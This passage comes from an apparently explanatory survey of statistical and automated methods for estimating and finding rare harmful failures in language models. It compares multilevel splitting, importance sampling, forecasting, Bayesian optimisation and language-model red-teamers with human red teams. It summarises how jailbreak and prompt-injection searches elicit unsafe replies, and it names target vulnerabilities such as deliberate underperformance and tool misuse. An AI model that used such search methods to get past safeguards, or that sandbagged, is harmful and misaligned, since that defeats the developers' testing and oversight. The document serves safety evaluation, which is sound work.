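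Wu and Hilton also give the theoretical example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse, so nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash. However, the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### When the search finds nothing

Parulekar and Liu found on the same benchmark that both searches often failed to find any trigger for the rarest targets and so gave estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton's results partly hid this problem. Their loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment replaced zeros with small positive numbers, but a tester in practice wouldn't know the true probabilities.

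Parulekar and Liu's alternative uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If s is a score that reaches the threshold τ when the event happens, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ are intermediate levels, then

Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Their method, GA-AMLS, applies this to activations instead of text:

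1. Record activations from about 65,000 random inputs and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
3. Set a level that 40% of them reach, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move the copies in small random steps that keep them above the level and plausible under the fitted distribution.
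5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target token is in the lead, then multiply the shares that survived.

About 800 of the 2,000 activations pass each level, so the pass rate of 0.4 is easy to measure. About 23 levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion, since 0.4²³ is about 0.7 in a billion.

The next table compares the methods under two scoring rules that allow estimates of zero. The first penalises an estimate that is too low by some factor about as much as one too high by the same factor. The second is close to Wu and Hilton's formula and penalises low estimates much more heavily. Losses are comparable only within each rule.

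| Method | Equal penalties: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Heavier penalty for low estimates: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17.3, 50.8, 27.6 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| Recombined activations | 67.3, 53.7, 47.0 | 7.9, 2,020, 857 |
| Position-by-position search | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

When high and low estimates were penalised equally, splitting did clearly better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as recombined activations on the two-layer model. When low estimates were penalised more heavily, recombined activations did better on all three. Recombined activations tend to give overestimates, while splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. Under Wu and Hilton's formula for the heavier penalty, an estimate 1,000 times too high has a loss of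 5.9 and one 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992, so a few very low estimates can decide the ranking. The heavier penalty makes sense if overlooking a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

The two searches rank last under both rules, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking. The treatment of zeros is probably the main reason, although Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results. Their comparison is closer to practice because they score the estimates without adjusting them to match known answers.

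The reference values used as the true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets. For a one-in-a-billion target, the value is based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, so its standard error is about 48% of the value. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer consistently beat the other methods under the equal-penalty rule. But it still did much better than recombined activations on targets with probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million, with losses of 12 to 21 compared with 45 to 73.

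Splitting is also slow. On the two-layer model it took nearly seven minutes per target, while recombining activations took about a second. Splitting also estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may not match the real one. In a test with 12 targets and hexadecimal inputs, fitting a bell curve made 11 of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. With the distribution the researchers normally use, which allows more extreme values, only one was that far off.

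A search over activations may also reach some that no possible input would produce, similar to the dead areas of a VAE, and it doesn't give the tester a prompt to inspect or fix.

### Larger models

Later studies have used larger models, but they fix the prompt and estimate how often a randomly sampled answer to it is harmful. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the alteration. With models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

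*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also samples from an altered model, but tests much rarer events and has reliable reference values to check its estimates against. For one family of events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included. The larger model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples.

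An altered model can still miss some kinds of harmful answer, and the estimate will then usually be too low, as in the example with the suspicious prompts. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and instead split partly written answers into copies. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each carry 1% of the total probability, and 2 of them look likely to become harmful. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each carrying 0.04%, and 50 of the others, each carrying 1.96%. The total is still 100%, so picking the wrong answers to copy makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average.

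These methods generally need access to the model's internals, so they mainly suit developers. A developer could use them to improve a search over prompts, as Angell and colleagues suggest. When two prompts cause failures too rarely for repeated queries to tell them apart, good estimates of their failure probabilities would help the search identify which is more likely to cause one.

Angell and colleagues' results also suggest such a search would be difficult. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, although the lower figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling. A GP that predicts similar scores for similar prompts would predict such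 jumps poorly.

### Forecasting from a random sample

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures without searching for them. They take a random sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and measure each query's elicitation probability (its chance of causing the bad behaviour). They then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger sample.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

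For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the worst of 10,000 and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for the worst of 100,000. A tester who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, but the trend in these probabilities would still indicate the risk at larger numbers of queries.

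Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about dangerous substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

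The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, so it can't account for a new kind of attack. It also requires a random sample, because the ten highest scores from a guided search would be higher than those from the same number of random queries, which would distort the trend.

Jones and colleagues think forecasting and optimisation have different weaknesses. Optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss important ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

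### Could latent-space search measure a failure rate?

None of these studies uses a VAE, a GP or an acquisition function, so they don't test latent-space Bayesian optimisation directly. The method's results can't be converted into a failure rate as they stand. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate D(x)/q(x). Standard Bayesian optimisation doesn't meet this condition because at each step it picks the input with the highest acquisition value, so no other input has any chance of being chosen.

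Pool-based search would be fairly easy to adapt. The tester could pick each prompt at random, giving prompts with high predicted scores better odds and all others a small chance. The tester would then know both D(x) and q(x) for every prompt in the pool.

The calculation is harder with a decoder because the tester doesn't know how likely a user is to send a particular decoded prompt, and several codes may decode to the same one. The tester could weight codes instead of prompts, using p(z)/q(z), where p(z) is the VAE's prior, but this would measure the failure rate among prompts decoded from codes drawn from the prior. That rate would match the rate in real use only if those prompts closely resembled the ones users send, including the unusual prompts most likely to cause rare failures.

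Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside a guided estimate, and relying on the random result if it includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and protects against a poor predictor when failures are fairly common. But if only one test in a billion fails, random testing would almost certainly find no failures, so it couldn't reveal what the guided search had missed.

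## Which failures does the search miss?

Guided search is most likely to miss failures on inputs unlike those its decoder learned from, and failures unlike those it has already found. Testers can measure or narrow some of these gaps, but doing so usually means missing some failures they would otherwise have found.

### Inputs the search can't produce

A search can't test an input that its decoder never generates. This limit is often deliberate. Kang and colleagues built SINVAD to search only among plausible images that resemble the training data. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* also relies on VAEs assigning higher probability to inputs like their training data. The limit keeps the search away from garbled text and images of static, but also from prompts written in a cipher if the VAE learned from everyday messages.

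A tester can estimate this gap with failures from another source, such as published jailbreaks. The tester encodes and decodes each one, then sends the result to the target model. If only 40 of 200 jailbreaks still work, the search will probably have trouble reaching most failures of that type. This test tends to overestimate the gap slightly, because a suitable code may exist even if the encoder doesn't produce it. It also covers only known types of failure.

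Pool-based search misses fewer kinds of failure when the pool is larger. If 1 in 100,000 prompts triggers a given kind of failure, a pool of 63,000 random prompts has a 47% chance of containing an example, and a pool of a million almost certainly contains one. If only 1 in 10 million does, the chances are 0.6% for the smaller pool and 10% for the larger. Enlarging the pool improves coverage without any queries to the target model.

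A search over named attributes can't vary anything its designers left out. Le Coz and colleagues varied a dog's colour and surroundings, for example, but not whether something was partly hiding it. They also warn that generated images don't cover everything that can occur in the real world.

### A box of the wrong shape

Even if the decoder can produce an input that causes a failure, the search may miss it by looking in the wrong part of the latent space. Testers usually restrict the search to a box around the centre, partly to avoid dead regions, which are far from any training input's code and decode to unrealistic results. Moss and colleagues argue that a box doesn't avoid these regions when the space has many dimensions.

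Random codes from a VAE's prior are almost never near the centre. Each of a code's 128 coordinates comes from a standard bell curve, so its square averages 1. The squares add up to about 128, so a typical code is about √128 ≈ 11.3 from the centre, and about 95% of codes lie between 9.9 and 12.7. The prior's density is highest at the centre, but there is very little volume there. A thin shell of radius 10 has 2^127 times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 5, which far outweighs its lower density.

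Now suppose the search covers a box from −δ to δ in every dimension. Two formulas show how well the box fits the shell:

share of prior codes inside the box = Pr(|z| < δ)^128

typical radius of a random point in the box = δ√(128/3).

The second formula holds because a number drawn uniformly between −δ and δ has an average square of δ²/3. With δ = 3, the share is 0.9973^128, or 71%, and the typical radius is 19.6. With δ = √3 (about 1.73), the share is 0.9167^128, or about 1 in 68,000.

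| Region | Share of prior codes inside | Typical radius of a point in the region |
|---|---|---|
| The prior itself | 100% | 11.3 |
| Box with δ = 3 | 71% | 19.6 |
| Box with δ = 1.73 | 0.0015% | 11.3 |

The larger box contains most of the codes the decoder trained on, but they occupy almost none of its volume. A search that spreads its queries evenly through this box would place nearly all of them in dead regions. An acquisition function that favours uncertainty could do even worse, because it may select points near the corners, at a radius of 34. Points in the smaller box are at the right distance from the centre, but the box excludes every code with any coordinate beyond 1.73, and a typical prior code has about 11.

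Real training data can be even more concentrated. When Moss and colleagues encoded 5,000 training molecules with a 128-dimensional VAE, 95% of the codes lay in a shell only 0.06 thick. In two dimensions the problem nearly disappears, because a box with δ = 3 contains 99.5% of prior codes and is only modestly too large. This may be one reason plain Bayesian optimisation did much better in two dimensions than in 128 in the benchmark by González-Duque and colleagues.

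COWBOYS, Moss and colleagues' method, avoids the box by using a sampler that stays near the shell. From a code z, it proposes

z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βε,

where ε is a random draw from the prior and β sets the size of the step. If z has a squared length of 128, the average squared length of z′ is (1 − β²) × 128 + β² × 128, which is again 128. An ordinary random step, z + βε, would add β² × 128 on average and drift outwards.

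Changing the shape of the search seems to help only slightly by itself. The version of COWBOYS with its GP in the latent space had a higher average score than TuRBO, which searches in boxes, on 13 of the 25 molecule tasks, a lower score on seven and the same score on five. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The search may also miss some rare failures because it stays near the shell. About 1 in 100,000 codes drawn from the prior lies more than 14.4 from the centre, so a type of failure with that base rate could lie entirely outside the region where the sampler draws most of its codes.

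### Too many failures of one kind

A search that rewards only harmfulness can keep selecting the same family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose half of all queries close to a known failure also fail, while finding a new kind of failure takes 1,000 random queries on average. With 5,000 queries, a search that stays near the known failure will find about 2,500 failures of one kind. A search that uses 1,000 queries near the known failure and 4,000 random ones will find about 500 failures of the known kind and one each of about four new kinds. About 10% of its queries find failures, compared with 50% for the first search, but its results are probably more useful to a developer.

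The simplest way to keep the search from returning similar failures is to penalise repetition. Lee and colleagues penalise repeated wording, but a paraphrase that exposes the same weakness can avoid the penalty. Level-set sampling doesn't reward raising the score of a known failure further, but it doesn't guarantee variety either. Huang and colleagues assign topics to new questions because a language model given failed maths problems about counting apples tends to write more problems about counting apples.

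Assigning topics sometimes reduced the number of failures found. For the four target models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered the failure rate on maths questions by 21% to 26% in relative terms (from 20.5% to 15.3% for GPT-5). On StrategyQA-style questions, the failure rate rose for three of the four models, including GPT-5 (from 15.4% to 17.2%), perhaps because the wider range of topics exposed weaknesses that the original examples didn't.

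Another approach is to search for several distinct optima at once. Maus, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization*, introduced a method called ROBOT that looks for M solutions x₁, …, x_M. The first is the input with the highest score. Each later one is the highest-scoring input that satisfies

δ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ τ for every earlier solution xⱼ,

where δ here measures how different two inputs are and τ is the smallest difference the user will accept. ROBOT runs M local searches in parallel, each in its own trust region, and ranks them. The top-ranked search has no restrictions, and each of the others discards candidates that are too similar to those of the searches ranked above it. All of them share one surrogate, so each query improves the predictions for every search.

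Maus and colleagues also ran ROBOT in a VAE's latent space, on two molecule tasks. They chose these tasks because the best molecules from LOL-BO, an earlier latent-space method, tended to be very similar, which is direct evidence that such searches concentrate on similar solutions. On one of the tasks, a search for 50 different molecules found its best molecule almost as quickly as a search for a single one. On a simulated lunar lander, however, finding 20 different control policies took about six times as many evaluations as finding one, though still far fewer than 20 separate searches would take.

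ROBOT needs one trust region per solution. Perera, Neumann and Neumann (2025), in *Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions*, warn that this can take a lot of computation, and may work poorly when the user wants many solutions on a small budget. They propose running the searches one after another, keeping each a minimum distance from the results of the earlier ones. Each search gets an equal share of the budget, so looking for ten kinds of failure with 1,000 queries leaves only 100 for each. They report good results on mathematical test functions, but these had at most 20 dimensions.

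A red-teamer would also have to define δ. If δ measures wording, ROBOT could return 50 paraphrases of one attack.

*Quality-diversity search* deals with this by sorting tests into categories and looking for the best one in each. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which keeps an archive of prompts in a grid whose axes might be the type of risk and the style of attack. At each step, the method picks a prompt from the archive and a target cell, and a language model adapts the prompt to fit the cell. The new prompt replaces the cell's current prompt if a judge finds that the new one draws a more unsafe reply.

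A grid leaves few queries for each cell. With ten risks and ten styles, 20,000 queries allow 200 per cell. If 1 in 1,000 prompts in a cell causes a failure, 200 random prompts have only an 18% chance of including one. Rainbow Teaming can do better because an attack that works for one risk, such as criminal planning, may need only small changes to work for another, such as cybercrime. That doesn't help with a failure that needs an entirely new kind of attack. The grid also covers only the features its designers chose. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* studies a method that replaces the grid with groups of prompts that have similar text.

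### Failures with a different cause

A surrogate predicts new failures from old ones, so it may wrongly predict that an input is safe when the model would fail on it for a new reason. Le Coz and colleagues, whose search has this limit, say that no method of selecting tests can guarantee finding every problem without testing everything.

A GP's uncertainty can help the search find failures far from the codes already tested. With the settings of the earlier worked example, a code far from every tested one has a predicted score of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, so a rule that favours uncertain codes may still test it, but a rule that gives uncertainty little weight won't. For example, with a failure threshold of 0.5, Huang and colleagues' rule would never select this code if β, its allowance for uncertainty, were 0, but it could if β were 1.

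The GP's uncertainty doesn't help find a failure that lies close to inputs that passed. Suppose a prompt that causes a failure is a tenth of a length scale away from one that scored 0. The GP predicts a score of 0 with an uncertainty of only 0.1, so almost any rule for choosing the next prompt will favour other regions, and the search will probably miss the failure.

Learning from other models can create a similar gap. When Huang and colleagues build the GP's kernel from other models' scores, a question's variance depends on how much those scores differ. If every earlier model answered a question correctly, its variance is zero. The GP then predicts with certainty that the new model will answer correctly too, so there is no reason to test that question. The search could therefore miss a weakness unique to the new model. Their published failure searches used embeddings instead, which don't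 have this particular problem.

One safeguard is to choose some tests for coverage, regardless of what the surrogate predicts. In Le Coz and colleagues' experiment, a set of tests that included every valid pair of attribute values would reveal a severe failure on red dogs in gardens, even if neither red dogs nor gardens caused failures on their own. Covering every pairing of the eight colours and seven locations takes at least 56 tests. Such sets were barely better than random selection at finding the worst combinations, but that comparison did not measure how well they rule out failures that depend on only two attributes.

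### What does full coverage mean?

Latent codes have no named attributes, but testers can still divide them into sections. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) splits each dimension of a VAE's latent space into k sections that are equally likely under the prior. A combination takes one section from each dimension, and coverage is the share of all combinations that contain at least one test. With three sections in each of eight dimensions, there are 3^8 = 6,561 combinations.

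They measured the coverage of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, using 28,000 images of each digit. Any single digit covered between 14% and 30% of the combinations, and all ten together covered 83.6%. *Neuron coverage*, an older measure based on which of the target network's neurons the tests activate, was about 73% for each digit and 73.5% for all ten, so it didn't distinguish the varied test set from the narrow ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) also cites research that found little correlation between neuron coverage and the quality of a test set.

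Sixteen percent of the combinations stayed empty. If the codes were spread out as the prior assumes, 280,000 images would put about 43 in each combination and leave practically none empty. Some of the empty combinations may be dead regions and others may correspond to rare styles of handwriting, but the coverage figure can't show which.

This measure becomes impractical in larger latent spaces, since 128 dimensions with three sections each have about 10^61 combinations. *Combinatorial interaction testing* avoids this by covering only combinations of a few dimensions at a time. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) applies it to VAE codes to measure how varied a test set is. CIT4DNN (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues) uses it to generate tests, including deliberately rare ones. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola) reports that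 CIT4DNN's test sets reach 100% coverage.

Full coverage of this kind is weak evidence that rare failures are absent. Suppose a tester wants to cover every combination of sections for each set of three of the 128 dimensions. There are about 9.2 million combinations, but each test covers 341,376 of them, so about 500 random codes would probably cover them all. If 1 in 100,000 codes causes a failure, those 500 tests have only a 0.5% chance of finding one.

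Covering every set of three coordinates is only sure to find common failures. If a model fails whenever three coordinates are in particular sections, it fails on 1 in 27 random codes. A failure that depends on ten coordinates occurs on 1 in 59,049, and this coverage can miss it.

Coverage also applies only to inputs the VAE can represent. According to *TEASMA* (2023), Input Distribution Coverage first filters out inputs that don't resemble the VAE's training data. This stops unrealistic images from inflating the figure, but a test set can then reach 100% coverage without including any unusual inputs that the decoder can't produce.

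### Keeping some queries random

A guided search that finds a failure proves that the model sometimes fails, but a search that finds none shows only that the model passed on the inputs tested. Any broader claim has to rest on the surrogate's assumptions or on random sampling.

Huang and colleagues estimate a model's overall failure rate by averaging the GP surrogate's predictions across a whole benchmark. After 1 to 27 queries, their estimate is often within one percentage point of the true rate. That is impressive for common failures, but one percentage point is 1,000 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The method also assumes that the target behaves like the models the GP learned from. When they deliberately used poorly matched models, the estimation error was up to 100 times as large.

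A tester can bound the failure rate without such an assumption by setting aside r queries and drawing them independently from the distribution of interest. If none of them produces a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/r on the failure rate. This bound holds however the guided search uses the remaining queries. The table shows the options for a budget of 20,000 queries.

| Random queries | Guided queries | Upper bound if no random query fails |
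|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | None |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 15 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

Using half the budget for guided search only doubles the bound. The surrogate can also learn from the random results, so those queries still help the search. But the guided results must not influence which random queries the tester sends or how many. The random queries must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. For example, decoding random codes from a VAE gives a bound for the VAE's output, not for real users' prompts.

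If the developer changes the model to fix the failures, the bound no longer applies, because it describes the old version. The tester has to run the random queries again on the new version, and should draw fresh ones if any of the old ones influenced the changes.

Random queries can also be used to estimate the chance that the next random query will reveal a new kind of failure. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of random queries. If 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once in 5,000 random queries, the estimate is 0.24%. Results from the guided search can't be included in this calculation, because the search targets some kinds of failure more than others.

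Setting aside 5,000 queries for random sampling is a good safeguard against moderately common failures that the surrogate does not predict. These queries have a 99% chance of including a kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries, but only a 5% chance of including one that occurs once in 100,000. If the rarer failure is also unlike any the search has found, the guided queries may miss it too.

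## How does it compare with human testers and with language models that write tests?

No published study seems to have compared latent-space Bayesian optimisation with a live human red team on equal budgets. Lee and colleagues came closest by searching Bot Adversarial Dialogue, but it contains old conversations, so nobody could react to the target's replies. The best indirect evidence comes from comparisons of people with other automated methods, the strongest of which are language models that write tests, read the results and try again.

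Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to a fair comparison in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for six kinds of vulnerability, including deliberate underperformance, misuse of tools and leaks of private data. In their method, a language model writes tests from a curated set of examples, then rewrites the tests that score well or add something new. Three AI safety experts and three simpler automated methods, including an earlier generator of adversarial prompts called AdvPrompter, had the same query budget.

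| Method | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Kinds found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 5 | 4 |
| Three experts | 12 | 5 |
| Known attack templates | 18 | 6 |
| AdvPrompter | 23 | 6 |
| Language-model search | 47 | 6 |

The search had a limit of 1,000 prompts. If the human experts and the random generator used as many, the experts found one vulnerability per 83 prompts and the generator one per 200. The experts' lead over the generator could be due to chance, because the difference of 7 vulnerabilities has a standard error of about 4. The search's lead over the experts is too large to be explained that way. However, the researchers scored every method on their own rubric, under which a reply with made-up but realistic personal details could count as a data leak. The generator also assembled its prompts from templates and short runs of words, so random draws from a good pool of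 prompts might have done better.

Doubling the limit to 2,000 prompts raised the search's total only from 47 to 49, so it had probably already found most of what it could. The search used neither a GP nor a latent space, so the fact that it outperformed the experts is only indirect evidence for Bayesian optimisation.

### What human red-teaming finds and costs

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each turn had two chances of a failure. Most crowdworkers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. At that rate, all 38,961 conversations would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000.

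The failures ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical replies that involved no violence. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack successfully as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the other types of model showed no such trend. Roughly 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, so a pool of human-written attacks can be less varied than its size suggests.

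Recent competitions give a rough idea of how often human attempts succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 chats by 464 people with 13 models, or about one in 31. Finding failures this common is little evidence that people can find failures that occur once in 100,000 queries.

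In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attempts by 1,674 users at 30 security puzzles. People solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried when they worked entirely by hand, and 69.5% when they used a script for at least part of the work. But automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, about 59 times the average of 8 in manual sessions.

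Both gaps are hard to interpret because users chose their own method. People who can write scripts may be better at the puzzles, which would make automation look more effective than it is, but they may also save their scripts for the hardest puzzles, which would make it look less effective. The researchers also labelled most sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated, so part of the gap in attempts follows from the definitions. The median solving time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with a script, but people have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve in a minute.

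In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared people with an automated search on 29 matched tests of AI agents. The people as a group succeeded on every test, the best individual on 75%, and the search on 69% within 800 queries. A group has an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's skill, because only one member has to succeed on each test. A fair comparison would match the group against many separate runs of the search.

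### What people add

A person can suspect a weakness that no earlier result points to and test for it, whereas a surrogate predicts from past scores and chooses among inputs that a pool or decoder supplies. Language models can also supply some new ideas. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated tester that draws on a library of attack strategies. It succeeded 75% of the time with strategies that people had developed, 78% with strategies that a language model had proposed, and, with both, 82% according to the paper's table or 86% according to its text. Adding the human strategies to the model's therefore raised the success rate modestly, by 4 or 8 percentage points.

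People also know the setting in which a model will be used. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public exercises, one of which enrolled 457 people living in the US. In one task, they tried to make a film and television guide give away spoilers. A general harm classifier would pass a spoiler because it is harmless in most conversations, but for this product it is a failure. Another exercise tested for bias across nine countries and languages, where a judge has to know the local norms to recognise a harmful reply. The paper gives no failure counts, so it's unclear how many problems local testers found that others would have missed.

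Red-teamers seem less willing to hand over judging harm than any other part of their work. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 of them. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which interviewees described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Yet the red-teamers rarely took users' views into account, and gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. Human judgement can still catch problems that a harm score doesn't measure. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that their hardest models to break, which gave the least harmful of 16 possible replies, tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A judge that scored only harm would have counted those evasive replies as successes for the model.

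People also shape automated tests through the instructions they write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. Another language model wrote 100 tests for each of the 45 versions, and each test was run on five target models, for 22,500 runs in all. The vaguest and the most specific descriptions led to more successes than those in between.

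Instructions with examples also did better, and those that defined the harm did worse, but this evidence is weaker. The examples and definitions came with the original texts, and five texts are too few to separate the effects of individual features. The main conclusion should still hold for Bayesian optimisation, because the choice of the VAE's training data, the pool and the judge determines which failures the search can find.

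### Language models that write tests

Ganguli and colleagues describe early work from 2022 in which Perez and colleagues replaced the human red team with a language model. Starting from the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset, the model found groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively, and leaks of personal information and private training data. In 2023, Lee and colleagues' guided word edits easily beat two methods based on language models on the Bloom pool, but language models have improved greatly since then.

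The targets have too. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, the language model's tests failed when the researchers sent them as first written, so they had to add a step that repeatedly revises each test against the target. The newer language-model testers differ mainly in the feedback they use for such revisions.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an *investigator*, a language model that takes a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt to elicit it. They first collect the target model's replies to many ordinary prompts and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. The investigator then writes several prompts for each goal and learns to prefer those that make the wanted reply more probable. It can therefore learn from prompts that come close to producing the reply, but the method requires access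 to the target's output probabilities.

On its own, the second stage can reduce variety. In some runs, the investigator learned to do little except ask the target to repeat the wanted text. The researchers therefore run that stage several times, with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that prompt x produces reply y, q(x | y) is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write x to get y, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A prompt that follows an old strategy has a high q and gets a lower reward, so the formula favours new strategies. In an experiment with ordinary web text, entropy, a measure of how varied the prompts are, fell from 0.90 to 0.40 in the first round. It rose to 1.43 when the researchers combined the investigators from four rounds.

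In the web-text experiment, the first stage of training alone took a million replies from the target, or about 244 for each of the 4,096 test goals. The investigator can then write prompts for new goals without further training, so the number of training queries per goal falls as a tester uses it on more goals. A GP needs no such preparation, but it normally starts each new search with nothing learned from earlier ones.

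Li and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B support common misconceptions, using 3,600 goals and 25 prompts per goal. The investigator succeeded on 81.7% of the goals after the first stage and 85.2% after the full procedure, so the later rounds added little here. The same model served as both target and judge, which is a weakness. In one published example, the prompt is in the voice of someone turning into a vampire and the target continues the role-play, which is hard to call a factual error.

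*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining a surrogate with a language-model tester. A language model writes each test from an instruction that combines a harmful request with a tactic, taken from collections of about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics. The baseline combines them at random. The adaptive version uses a small neural network to predict how likely an instruction is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is, based on text embeddings shortened to ten numbers each.

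For each test, the method considers 500 random combinations, draws a random value from the network's predicted distribution for each one, and picks the combination with the highest value. This rule, *Thompson sampling*, serves as an acquisition function because an uncertain combination sometimes gets a high value and is then tested. The table gives the number of successes in 10,000 tests, with the number of different harmful requests among them in brackets.

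| Target model | Random combinations | Adaptive, more exploration | Adaptive, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Against Llama-3-70B, the version with less exploration had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more requests. The version with more exploration had far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests, so it was better at finding different failures. A classifier judged all the results. At least 8.8% of random combinations succeeded, so none of these failures was rare.

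The quality of the embeddings mattered, as it did in the molecule searches. The network learned faster from embeddings trained to place texts with similar meanings close together than from those of a standard language model. After training against Mistral-7B, the network succeeded in 25.4% of its tests on Llama-3-70B without retraining, compared with 8.8% for random combination. A tester could therefore do much of the learning on a weaker model, as Uesato and colleagues did.

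Each run used 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, and nearly all of it went to the three language models that wrote, answered and judged the tests. The adaptive runs took about as long as the random ones, so the surrogate added almost no GPU time.

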